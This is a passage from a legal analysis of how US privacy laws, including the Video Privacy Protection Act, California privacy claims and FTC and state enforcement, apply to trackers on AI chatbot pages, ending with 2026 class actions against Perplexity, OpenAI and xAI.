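The Supreme Court agreed to hear Salazar's appeal against Paramount on 26 January 2026 and heard argument on 14 October. The court's docket, *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025), showed no decision as of 20 November. The court usually decides cases argued in October by early the following July.

Salazar relies on the law's wording. Congress limited the protected information to "specific video materials or services" but left out the word "video" when it defined a consumer by "goods or services". On his reading, someone who bought a dog bandana at a Blockbuster video shop would be a consumer.

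Paramount Global's *Brief for Respondent* (2026) replies that the words "from a video tape service provider" limit the goods and services to videos. Judge Patricia Millett had made the same point in *Pileggi* by comparing a medical provider's patients with people who only buy a coffee in its foyer. Paramount also argues that Salazar's reading gives arbitrary results, because if two people watched the same free clip on a furniture maker's site, only the one who had once bought a recliner from the company could sue.

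That is a fair criticism of the result, but Paramount's reading also has an odd result. Suppose a reader gives a site her name and email address for a newsletter and then watches its videos. If the site tells Facebook what she watched, she has lost as much privacy as a paying subscriber would, but under Paramount's reading she has no claim.

At the argument, Justice Elena Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies could ask for consent or stop selling people's private information. Clement replied, sarcastically, that they could also put everything behind a paywall. When Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected such a literal reading, Salazar's lawyer answered that they were reluctant to believe Congress had meant what it wrote.

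Reporters had different impressions. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought Salazar would probably win, though several justices seemed inclined to limit such suits in some way. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasised the justices who feared a flood of lawsuits, and Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) criticised the conservative justices for siding with Paramount. A lawyer filing a claim now should prepare for a ruling either way.

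### What identifies a person

A consumer of a video provider has a claim only if the company disclosed information that identifies them as having requested or obtained a specific video. The list of Bork's rentals that the clerk released had his name on it, whereas a pixel sends numbers that Meta can usually match to a person but most other people cannot. The appeals courts disagree about whether those numbers identify a person under the Act.

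The First Circuit uses the broader test. In *Yershov v. Gannett* (2016), the USA Today app sent Adobe the titles of the videos a man watched, his phone's location and its Android device identifier. The court held that this information could identify him because Gannett, the newspaper's owner, could reasonably foresee that Adobe would work out who he was.

The Third Circuit chose a narrower test the same year in *In re Nickelodeon*, a suit over cookies and IP addresses collected from children who watched videos online. The court asked whether the information would let an ordinary person identify the viewer, and held that an IP address would not. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same test in *Eichenberger v. ESPN* (2017). ESPN had sent Adobe the serial number of a man's Roku streaming device and the names of the videos he watched. Adobe could allegedly have identified him from its other data,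 but the court held that ESPN was not responsible for Adobe's ability to do so.

The Second Circuit applied the ordinary-person test to the Meta Pixel in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025). A streaming service had allegedly sent Facebook the address of a video page and the viewer's Facebook account number. The judges doubted that an ordinary person would notice a title in a line of code, although the line contained the words "The Roast of Ric Flair", separated by characters such as `%20`. They also concluded that an ordinary person would not know that the account number identified a Facebook account. A month later, in a suit against the National Football League, the same court said that *Solomon* had "effectively shut the door for Pixel-based VPPA claims". In October 2025, a trial judge dismissed Salazar's other case on this ground, although Salazar had earlier won on who counts as a consumer.

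The Second Circuit reasoned partly that a company must disclose the information knowingly, so its liability should not depend on how sophisticated the recipient is. That reason is less convincing for a pixel, since the company chooses to send the data to Meta and knows that Meta runs Facebook. A federal judge in Wisconsin rejected the ordinary-person test in *Manza v. Pesi* (2025). Under that test, he wrote, the clerk could lawfully have disclosed Bork's rental history by replacing Bork's name with an ID number that the reporter had supplied.

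The Supreme Court has declined to settle the issue, turning down two petitions from the Second Circuit cases (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Ballard Spahr is the law firm that defended the public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN against a pixel suit, which a judge in Washington dismissed on 9 March 2026.

| Appeals court | Must the purchase or subscription involve video? | Is a code that mainly the recipient can match enough? |
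|---|---|---|
| First | – | Yes, if the match was foreseeable |
| Second | No | No |
| Third | – | No |
| Sixth | Yes | – |
| Seventh | No | – |
| Ninth | – | No |
| D.C. | Yes | – |

A dash means none of these rulings decided the point. In New York, a newsletter reader counts as a consumer but will probably fail to show that the site identified them if it sent only a Facebook ID number. In Boston, that number could be enough.

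Pixel claims can still survive the ordinary-person test in California, where many chatbot suits begin. In *Stark v. Patreon*, a San Francisco suit against a site where fans pay creators for videos and other work, the judge dismissed the first complaint because it did not say that the plaintiffs' Facebook profiles contained anything that identified them. After they amended it, he let the VPPA claim proceed. A complaint in California should therefore state what a stranger would find by opening the plaintiff's profile.

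AI may also weaken the test. Bloomberg Government's *AI Tools Likely to Muddy Reach of Video Privacy Protection Law* (2025) reports that tools able to interpret code are making it harder for judges to decide which disclosures the law covers. An ordinary person can now paste a tracker's request into a chatbot and ask what it means. If judges take this into account, the encoded title in *Solomon* would count as easy to read, though the person would still have to look up the account number on Facebook.

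### Knowledge and consent

The company must also have known what it was disclosing. In *In re Hulu Privacy Litigation*, viewers sued over a Facebook "Like" button on Hulu's video pages. The request that loaded the button contained the page's address and, for signed-in Facebook users, the `c_user` cookie. In 2015 the judge ruled for Hulu because the viewers had no evidence that Hulu knew Facebook might combine the two. A company would find it harder to argue today that it didn't know this, after several hundred lawsuits over the same combination.

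Consent is a complete defence, but a company cannot put it in its terms of service, because the request must be separate from the customer's other legal and financial obligations. Since 2013 a customer can consent once for up to two years. Before that, the company needed written permission for each disclosure. An ordinary cookie banner that mentions analytics and advertising but not videos may not qualify.

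### How the suits have ended

Bloomberg Law's *Video Privacy Class Action Wave Slowed by High Dismissal Rate* (2023) analysed federal web-tracking cases up to 17 November 2023. Plaintiffs dropped 34 of them, nearly half of those concluded in the previous three years, before the company responded. Judges dismissed at least 19 others at the company's request, and more than a dozen ended in individual settlements. A few, including cases against Sony and the Boston Globe, led to class settlements worth millions of dollars.

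Some plaintiffs in the 34 dropped cases probably gave up, while others may have accepted a private payment, and the court record normally doesn't show which. One defence lawyer guessed that companies might receive ten demand letters for every lawsuit, so the court figures may miss most of the money paid.

The Retail Litigation Center followed 40 suits filed against retailers between December 2022 and August 2023. Eight "testers", people who visit websites to look for violations, brought 39 of them. One of the videos at issue was a silent six-second loop of a woman walking on a beach. Plaintiffs dropped half of the suits before the retailer answered the complaint. None of the 40 reached summary judgment, a decision on class certification or a class settlement.

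The group filed its brief in support of Paramount. Claims against retailers are the weakest because retailers sell clothes and furniture, not videos, so the retailers' record is weak evidence of how a streaming service would fare.

Filings have fallen since their peak. The group counted 129 suits in 2023, 112 in 2024, 65 in 2025 and 19 in the first five and a half months of 2026. Its lawyers searched databases for the text of complaints, so the true numbers may be higher. Bloomberg Law's sources attributed the early decline to plaintiffs' losses in court and to companies removing pixels from their video pages.

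### Three kinds of AI service

No suit over a chatbot's trackers appears to have included a VPPA claim so far. The 2026 complaint about ChatGPT relies on the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and the privacy right in California's constitution, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Faces Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Data Sharing*. A suit against Perplexity, since dismissed, relied on CIPA and the same constitutional right, Tech Policy Press reports. *Suufi v. MediaLab.Ai* (2022) is a VPPA suit, but despite its name, MediaLab.Ai mainly owns media apps and websites.

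The elements apply differently to a chatbot that only writes text, one that shows videos and a service that makes them:

| Element | Text-only chatbot | Chatbot that shows or recommends videos | Video generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video provider | No | Doubtful, unless a streaming company runs it | Plausible |
| Consumer | No | May depend on the *Salazar* ruling | Yes, for a subscriber |
| Specific video | No | Only if the data names a video the user asked for or opened | Possibly, through the prompt or the clip's title |
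| Identified person | Depends on the identifier and the court | Depends on the identifier and the court | Depends on the identifier and the court |

#### A text-only chatbot

A company that sells only written answers does not rent, sell or deliver videos, so its users cannot be consumers under either side's reading in *Salazar*. If the company also sells a video tool, a plaintiff could argue that it is a video provider. A ruling for Salazar could then make every account holder a consumer, including people who have never made a video.

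A Video Privacy Protection Act claim over a leaked text chat would still fail because the tracker received no information about a specific video. In a Delaware suit against a healthcare learning platform, the plaintiff alleged that pixels had sent users' phone numbers and Facebook IDs to Meta and TikTok, along with the fact that the users had subscribed to a site containing videos. The complaint did not identify any video that a user had watched. GRSM, the platform's law firm, reports an early victory in the case. That platform did offer videos, so a chatbot user whose data concerns only text would have an even weaker claim.

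#### A chatbot that shows or recommends videos

Suppose the woman from chat.example asks for a documentary about addiction. If the chatbot answers with a list of titles, it hasn't delivered a video, and she hasn't asked for any particular film. If it gives her a link to YouTube and she clicks it, YouTube delivers the video.

An embedded player is a closer case because the video appears inside the chat. The chat company would argue that YouTube still supplies the video and that its own business is answering questions, just as the cinema's was selling tickets. ESA, the video-game industry's trade association, made a related argument to the Supreme Court about games that contain video within a larger interactive product. Her lawyer would reply that a service that routinely puts videos in its answers is delivering them, whoever stores the files. The Eighth Circuit's reasoning favours the company,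 but a chatbot that charged for access to a library of recorded lessons would be more like Zumba.

A claim also depends on who receives the information. When the YouTube player loads, the browser sends Google a request identifying the video, just as Genspark's map sent Google what the user had typed. If Google is the company supplying the video, it has learned only what its own customer requested. To bring a claim, the user would need evidence that the chat company also disclosed the video to someone else, for example by putting its name in a page title that Meta's pixel collected. The same problem would arise on Gemini, since Google owns both the chatbot and YouTube.

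A chatbot user would have the strongest claim against a streaming service that ran its own chatbot. The service is a video provider, its subscribers are consumers on any reading of the Act, and a message such as "play" followed by a film's name requests a specific video. If a session replay tool copied that message along with the user's name, the service would have disclosed nearly the same kind of information as the video store clerk who gave a reporter Robert Bork's rental history.

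#### A video generator

A service that generates videos from written descriptions delivers videos as its main business, and its paying users subscribe to video. They would therefore count as "consumers" even under the Sixth and D.C. Circuits' reading of the term.

The word "prerecorded" in the Act might exclude AI-generated video clips. Judges have excluded live broadcasts from the law, and a generated clip does not exist when the user asks for it. But the service finishes the file before the user plays it, which makes it more like a recording than a broadcast. The argument for excluding generated clips is even weaker if the site also has a gallery of clips that other people made earlier.

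The prompt could meet the requirement that the information identify a specific video, because it describes exactly what the user requested. It may reveal more than a film title would, since no one else may ever have asked for that scene. The company could respond that Congress was protecting people's choices among existing works, and that a prompt is an instruction to make a new one. But the law covers videos that a person "requested or obtained", which seems broad enough to include existing videos and those made on request.

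No published audit has tested a video generator for this leak. The nearest case is SeaArt, an image generator that sent readable chat text to Clarity and a hashed email to TikTok. If a video generator did the same, Microsoft could receive the description of the clip along with the name and email address that Clarity copied from the page. That could meet even the ordinary-person test, because anyone could read the recording. The hashed email sent to TikTok would probably fail that test, but it could be enough under the First Circuit's test if TikTok was likely to match it to a user.

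### Why a chat title is different

Requests from video pages and chat pages look almost the same, and both can contain the page's address, its title and a cookie linked to the visitor. If the woman had signed in to Facebook in the same browser, Meta could receive her account number in `c_user` with the title "Employer access to rehab records". An auditor who starts with an empty browser would not see that cookie, because Facebook sets it only when someone signs in. The chatbot audits did record the `_fbp` cookie, but it holds a number for the browser, which an ordinary person could not look up.

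The title on a sports site identifies a video that the visitor opened, while the title on chat.example describes a conversation, which the VPPA does not protect. This is true even if the title names a film. "Where to stream Casablanca" shows that the user was interested in the film, but she asked chat.example for advice, not for the film itself.

The law gives more protection to a viewer's choice of film than to a question about rehab because Congress was responding to one scandal and dropped a proposal that would have gone further. As the Retail Litigation Center notes, the bill originally covered libraries as well as video shops. The dropped library provisions matter here because a question to a chatbot has more in common with a question to a librarian than with a video rental.

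## Other private claims and action by regulators

A wiretap claim can fail because Meta read a chat's title a moment too late, and a video claim fails because the title names no video. Plaintiffs therefore add claims that depend on neither. Most of these come from California law:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | An intentional intrusion into something the plaintiff reasonably expected to be private, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive |
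| California constitutional right to privacy | A legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion |
| Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) | Someone knowingly accessed a computer and took or used its data without permission, causing its owner damage or loss |
| Breach of contract | A contract, the plaintiff's own performance, a broken promise and resulting harm |
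| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice that cost the plaintiff money or property |

### Intrusion and the constitutional right

Californians voted the right to privacy into their constitution in 1972, and in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) the state's Supreme Court held that it binds private organisations as well as the government. Judges usually decide claims under this right together with the older common-law claim of intrusion, because both depend on how much privacy the plaintiff could expect and how serious the invasion was. Neither claim requires that a message was intercepted in transit. The constitutional right also covers the misuse of information that a company obtained properly, so it suits cases of server-side forwarding better than the intrusion claim does.

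Most claims fail because the invasion of privacy isn't considered serious enough. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a shop used customers' postcodes to find their home addresses and send them advertising. The California Court of Appeal called this "routine commercial behavior". A federal judge reasoned similarly in *Low v. LinkedIn* (2012), where LinkedIn had allegedly given other companies its members' ID numbers and the addresses of profile pages they viewed. Claims over a chatbot that sends a tracker only an identifier or a private link face much the same difficulty.

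In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit made these claims harder to bring in federal court. Microsoft Clarity had recorded a woman's visit to a pet-supplies website. The judges held that she lacked standing because the recording did not resemble the highly offensive intrusions that the common law recognises. They compared it to a shop assistant watching customers. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that defends companies in such suits, notes that the judge in *Lewis v. Magnite* then relied on *Popa* to refuse class certification. Recording a chat about dog food may not be much more intrusive than recording someone buying it, but recording a chat about rehab is.

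Plaintiffs can also argue that deceit made the tracking offensive. The Third Circuit accepted this argument in *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement* (2015), where it rejected the federal wiretap claim but allowed the California privacy claims. Google had allegedly bypassed the cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser while telling people that the blocking worked. A year later, in *In re Nickelodeon*, the court rejected the video-privacy claim but allowed an intrusion claim against Viacom, which had told parents that it collected no personal information about their children.

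The Safari users won that argument on appeal. But on 27 August 2026, more than 14 years after the first complaint, Judge Joshua Wolson refused to certify a class, according to Mayer Brown, which represented Google.

### Rodriguez v. Google

A jury accepted the deceit argument in *Rodriguez v. Google*. The case concerned Google's Web & App Activity account setting, in particular a supplemental setting for activity on other companies' sites and apps. Many app developers use Google's Firebase analytics code to measure what people do in their apps. When users turned the setting off, Google kept collecting this data but did not attach it to their accounts. Google argued that its wording had promised control only over what it saved in the account.

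On 3 September 2025, eight jurors in San Francisco found Google liable for intrusion and for violating the constitutional right to privacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025). They rejected Google's consent defence and awarded $425,651,947. The class had 98 million users with 174 million devices, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026), so the award came to about $4.34 per person. The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion.

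Some of the most damaging evidence came from inside Google. In a survey the company had commissioned, participants expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity. One employee had called the wording "very deceptive" and warned that it gave users a "false sense of security".

#### Why the class survived

After the trial, Google asked Judge Richard Seeborg to decertify the class, which would have cancelled the verdict. It argued that whether the collection was offensive depended on which apps each person used. Anibal Rodriguez, the lead plaintiff, had objected to Google having data from his sleep apnoea app and an app connected to his home cameras, but said data from the retailer Target's app was "not a big deal".

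Seeborg refused in January 2026, in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote that the plaintiffs' main complaint was that Google had collected data after saying it would not, and that a jury could decide that claim for everyone at once. This reasoning is useful to chatbot users because, if a company made the same false promise to all of them, a lawyer would not have to separate the people who asked about an illness from those who asked for recipes.

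#### What the judge refused

The focus on deceit also limited what the plaintiffs could win. They wanted an order making Google stop the collection, delete the data and destroy the algorithms built with it. Seeborg replied that the collection was unlawful only because Google had misdescribed it. Google had since changed its settings page to tell users that, whatever they choose, it can collect data not associated with their account. He thought this cured the main problem, and that the damages had already paid for the data Google kept. A chat company that lost a similar case might therefore be able to keep its trackers by rewriting its privacy policy.

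The plaintiffs also asked for $2.36 billion of Google's profits. Seeborg rejected this because they had already had a chance to win adequate damages from the jury, and because their estimate was unreliable. Their expert had counted revenue from ads that led to a download or purchase, when the relevant figure was the additional revenue Google earned because it had the data. There was evidence that about 80% of advertisers also used another company to measure their results.

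In late August 2026 Seeborg denied Google's motion for judgment and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial, writing that "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost" (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026). He awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million (Law360, *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*), which leaves about $2.85 per class member before other costs. Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September (MediaPost, *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 2026).

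Google cited the Microsoft ruling in arguing to Seeborg that collecting de-identified data cannot be highly offensive, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit accepts that argument, a chatbot user could still distinguish a case in which a conversation title reached Meta with a hashed email address, since Meta could match the title to a person. The user would have more trouble finding a promise as clear as a switch turned to "off".

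### Computer access, contract and unfair competition

#### The computer-access law

The *Rodriguez* jury rejected the CDAFA claim. It gave no reasons, but Google argued that the jurors must have found either that the company did not knowingly access the phones or that it had permission to use the data.

The requirement of "damage or loss" is often the harder one for a user to meet. California wrote the law against hacking, and it mentions the cost of checking whether an intruder has damaged a computer. Trackers rarely cause users that expense. Some federal judges have accepted that a person loses something when a company profits from their data, but the judge in *Cottle v. Plaid* (2021) held that a loss in the data's value was not enough. The *Rodriguez* plaintiffs sought a new trial because Seeborg had not given the jury their proposed instruction on "damage or loss", but he decided that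 they had not explained how it could have changed the result, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026).

The claim has done better in the hospital case against Meta, where Judge Orrick certified it for all four classes. It is most plausible against a chatbot tracker when the tracker's script reads the page or a cookie in the user's browser. It fits server-side forwarding poorly because the chat company copies the data from its own computers.

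#### Contract

A contract claim needs a specific promise that forms part of the contract. In the 2020 Facebook tracking case, the Ninth Circuit revived the users' privacy claims but not their contract claim, because the statements they relied on were not part of the agreement they had accepted. A chat company could raise the same defence if its assurance appears only on a help page. A lawyer should therefore check whether the terms of use incorporate that page or the privacy policy.

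A contract claim also requires a promise that covers the leak. The vague wording that LeakyLM criticises in chatbots' privacy policies may be poor disclosure, but it is not a promise to keep chats from trackers. Contract claims would be much stronger where Bekos and colleagues found that a site's policy denied any sharing for targeted advertising while advertising pixels on the site collected titles.

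Even a clear promise from a company does not guarantee that a court will certify a class. Google faced another suit from Chrome users who had not synchronised the browser with their Google accounts and said that Google tracked them anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* notes that the Ninth Circuit revived the case because an average user probably would not have understood what they were giving up. The trial judge then declined to certify a class.

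Someone who used a free chatbot must also explain what they lost because of the breach, while a paying subscriber can say that privacy was part of what they bought.

#### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids a broad range of business conduct, but since 2004 private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under it. That is difficult to show for people who paid nothing. In *In re Facebook Privacy Litigation* (2011), a federal judge dismissed a claim under this law because Facebook was free and he did not consider its users' personal information to be property. The judge in *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), the Chrome case, did consider such information to be property and let the claim proceed.

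Paying subscribers have a better argument. The California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that people who buy a product because of a false label have lost money if they would not otherwise have bought it. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a false privacy promise could make the same argument. But she could win only an order to stop the practice or the return of money she had paid, and her subscription fee went to the chat company, not to Meta. A federal judge might also refuse either remedy if damages under another claim would be adequate.

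### State privacy and health-data statutes

Twenty states now have general consumer privacy laws in force, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Almost all leave enforcement to state officials. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets individuals sue, but only over certain security failures.

The CCPA claim has two difficult parts. The plaintiff must show that someone accessed the data, or that the company disclosed it, without authorisation and because the company did not maintain reasonable security. The data must also be on a short list, which includes a person's name together with medical information or an identity number, and an email address together with its password. A successful plaintiff can receive damages set by statute, originally $100 to $750 per incident, without proving financial loss.

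Judges disagree about whether a company has failed to maintain security when it installs the tracker itself. In *Hayden v. Retail Equation* (2022), shops had given customer data to a company that scored shoppers for return fraud. The judge dismissed the CCPA claim, reasoning that sharing the data was a business decision and not a security failure. Two judges in San Francisco later let tracker claims proceed against a therapy-booking site in *M.G. v. Therapymatch* (2024) and a bank in *Shah v. Capital One* (2025). They read "disclosure" to include letting a tracker collect data.

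The reading in *Hayden* seems closer to the statute, which requires that the disclosure result from poor security. Even under the broader reading, most claims over chatbot leaks would fail because the Act's list of covered information does not include chat titles, hashed email addresses, or the full text of a conversation about someone's job. The Act also bars plaintiffs from using its other rules as the basis for a private suit under a different law.

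Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closer to filling the gap left by HIPAA. It applies to businesses, not only hospitals and insurers, and protects information that reveals a person's physical or mental health, including what a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect or share this information beyond what the service requires, and a signed authorisation to sell it. If the woman who asked chat.example about her rehab records lived in Washington, the Act could cover both her question and its title.

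She could sue through the state's Consumer Protection Act, but she would have to prove an injury to her "business or property", and distress at learning that Meta received the title would not be enough. The first suit under the health-data law, *Maxwell v. Amazon* (filed in Seattle in February 2025), tests how far the law's definition of health data extends. The plaintiff alleged that Amazon's advertising code in other companies' apps collected people's locations, which can reveal visits to a clinic. A chat that mentions an illness reveals health information more directly than a location does.

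### The FTC's health-data orders

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but private persons cannot sue under the same law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used both standards against companies whose trackers sent health data to advertisers:

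| Company | What the FTC alleged | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, drug discounts (2023) | It sent drug names and health conditions to Facebook, Google and others after promising not to share them with advertisers | $1.5 million penalty; a ban on sharing health data for advertising; a duty to ask recipients to delete it |
| BetterHelp, online therapy (2023) | It promised privacy, then sent email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and others | $7.8 million for customers; a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
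| Cerebral, online mental health care (2024) | Its trackers sent data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, while it advertised its service as discreet | $5.1 million in refunds; a $10 million penalty, with all but $2 million suspended; a ban on using health data for most advertising |

In all three cases, the FTC treated the broken assurances as deception and the failure to protect health data or obtain proper consent as unfairness. The FTC also said Cerebral had buried its data sharing in dense privacy policies. Cerebral's refunds, however, were for making subscriptions hard to cancel.

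The deception claims in these cases would apply to any chatbot company that broke a privacy promise. The unfairness claims are harder to extend because they depended on how sensitive the data was. A BetterHelp customer's email address alone revealed that the person was seeking therapy, while a ChatGPT user's address reveals only that the person uses a very popular service. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. GoodRx paid its penalty under a separate rule on reporting breaches of health records, which would not cover most chats.

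The FTC's 2024 case against Avast, which sold antivirus software and browser extensions, is a better precedent for non-medical chats. Avast had promised to protect people from online tracking while a subsidiary sold their browsing records to more than 100 companies. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its products for advertising. The FTC didn't have to show that any particular customer had visited a medical page.

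### California and failed opt-outs

The California Attorney General and a separate state privacy agency enforce the CCPA's right to opt out of having personal information sold or shared for advertising. They do not need to prove that anyone lost money or that a tracker read a message in transit. *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts six settlements by the two bodies in 2025, twice as many as in the previous three years combined.

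The case most relevant to chatbots is the Attorney General's $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a publisher of health articles. Healthline's trackers allegedly kept sharing data after readers opted out, including through Global Privacy Control. The Attorney General also considered Healthline's cookie banner deceptive because its option to disable advertising cookies did not work. Healthline also sent advertisers article titles suggesting that the reader already had a particular illness. The Attorney General argued that readers would not expect this use of their data, and the settlement bars Healthline from sharing such titles.

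A chat title can reveal at least as much as an article title, so California could apply much of its reasoning about Healthline to a chatbot whose chat titles revealed an illness.

For chat titles on other subjects, the opt-out rules are more useful because they cover any personal information. The privacy agency fined the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178 in May 2025 after its opt-out tool failed for 40 days, and rejected the company's attempt to blame the tool's vendor. In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million because people who opted out on one device or streaming service could still have their data shared through another.

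The chatbot audits provide little evidence for such a case, since the Stony Brook team never refused cookies and the Madrid team refused them only from Spain. A regulator or researcher would have to repeat the tests in California with Global Privacy Control switched on.

### Regulators and chatbot trackers in 2026

No US regulator appears to have brought a public case in 2026 over trackers on an AI chatbot's pages, though state officials have been active on privacy and AI. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 307 enforcement activities by state attorneys general up to April. Kentucky's suit against the owner of Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), but it concerns the chatbot's human-like design.

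New state laws have a similar focus. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) notes that chatbot bills regulate what a chatbot tells its users, while the wiretap suits concern what it collects from them. A company could therefore comply with every new chatbot law and still send conversation titles to Meta.

In 2025 the FTC ordered Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI to explain, among other things, how their companion chatbots share user data with third parties (Kelley Drye, *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*). The orders gather information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In August 2025 the Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, partly over chatbots that appeared to offer confidentiality while their owners used conversations for targeted advertising. That concern is about the companies' own use of chats,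 but the same reasoning would apply if they passed chats to a tracker.

The IMDEA researchers sent their findings to data protection authorities in the EU and Britain on 13 April 2026, and Cornelißen reports that Spain's authority asked for a discussion at the European Data Protection Board's June meeting. Del Castillo reported in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (2026) that the authorities were analysing the findings in late September. Their legal question is simpler than the one facing American regulators because European law requires prior consent for tracking pixels, whatever the chat is about.

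### A chat about a pay rise

Suppose another chat.example user asks how to negotiate a higher salary, and the Meta Pixel sends Meta the conversation title "Preparing to ask for a raise" with the user's hashed email address. Washington's health-data law does not apply, and the data is not among the types that can support a private suit under the CCPA. The FTC's orders in health-data cases are relevant only to the extent that they penalize companies for breaking their promises.

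If chat.example had told users it didn't share their conversations with advertisers, the best of these private claims would be intrusion and violation of the constitutional right to privacy, argued as in *Rodriguez*. The user would not need to show that a pay rise is an especially sensitive subject, because the false assurance would make the conduct offensive. A contract claim would be worth adding if the terms contained the promise, particularly for a subscriber.

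The FTC or a state attorney general could bring a deception case on the same facts and would not need to certify a class. The potential penalties are large. New Mexico asked a judge in October 2026 to penalise Meta $35 billion to $40 billion after a jury found that the company had misrepresented its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. Meta argued for $345 million to $3.45 billion.

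If chat.example had made no such promise but ignored the user's opt-out, California's officials would have the clearest case, and the user could not sue over the failed opt-out itself. If there was neither a promise nor an opt-out, none of these routes would work well, and the user would do better with a claim under section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which protects the contents of a message whether it is about a salary or an illness.

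## Suits against AI chat companies and the defences they meet

Chatbot users began bringing these claims to court in 2026, filing at least four proposed class actions over trackers between 31 March and 14 May: one against Perplexity, two against OpenAI and one against xAI. Two of the plaintiffs dropped their cases within weeks. In the other two cases, no judge appears to have ruled on the privacy claims by early December, so the plaintiffs' allegations about the trackers remain unproven.

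| Case | Filed in 2026 | Federal court | Alleged recipients | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Noel v. Perplexity* | 31 March | Northern California | Meta, Google | Dropped on 1 May |
| *Lim v. OpenAI* | 5 May | Northern California | Meta, Google | Dropped on 13 May |
| *Couture v. OpenAI* | 13 May | Southern California | Meta, Google | No known ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss |
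| *Skaggs v. X.AI* | 14 May | Northern California | Google, Meta, TikTok | Judge refused to move the case to Texas |

Plaintiffs had already used wiretap laws against AI call-centre tools, most notably in *Ambriz v. Google*, as Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) recount in *The Wave Continues to Build*. The 2026 suits apply the same laws to what people type into chatbots.

### The Perplexity suit

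The first plaintiff, a Utah man who had used Perplexity both as a guest and with an account, sued Perplexity, Meta and Google as "John Doe". According to PPC Land (2026), his lawyers named the Meta Pixel, several Google advertising and analytics tools, and Meta's Conversions API, which receives data forwarded from a website's servers. They alleged that these tools collected the opening prompt of each conversation, any suggested follow-up question the user clicked, the email address given at sign-up and the URL of every chat. For people without a subscription, the URL allegedly contained the opening prompt and let anyone who had it read the whole conversation.

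Doe had asked about Social Security, retirement savings and shares in cannabis companies. He said that Meta and Google received "complete and partial transcripts" of these chats. The Mountain View Voice reports his claim that the data reached the two companies before Perplexity had seen it. His lawyers probably included that detail to meet California's requirement that someone read the message in transit.

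Doe also alleged that the trackers kept running in incognito mode, which his lawyers called a "sham", according to Tech Policy Press. Perplexity had said the mode created "anonymous threads" that did not save to a user's history and expired after 24 hours. Few users would expect a thread described as anonymous to reach Meta along with their email address, though Perplexity could answer that it had promised only not to keep the chats.

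The proposed classes covered chats from 7 December 2022 to 4 February 2026 and excluded people with paid Pro or Max subscriptions. The lawyers explained in a footnote that different terms applied to those subscribers. Those terms may have included an arbitration clause or a ban on class actions, which would explain the exclusion, but the lawyers did not say so.

The court randomly assigned the case to Judge Vince Chhabria. The year before, in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, he had ruled against a plaintiff because Meta had not read the pixel's data in transit. On 3 April he refused to let the Perplexity plaintiff stay anonymous, and the case became *Noel v. Perplexity*. Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta the same day. David Noel dropped the suit on 1 May, before any defendant had answered it. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026)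 quotes a cybersecurity commentator who thought the dismissal "tactical rather than final", since Noel can file the same claims again. Chhabria's earlier ruling gave Noel a good reason to prefer another judge, though his lawyers have not said this was why they withdrew.

In late June, Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Did Perplexity AI share your private conversations with third parties?* (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm's advertisement for clients, mentioned a "recently filed lawsuit" over the same trackers, which may be Noel's case or a newer one.

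### The suits over ChatGPT

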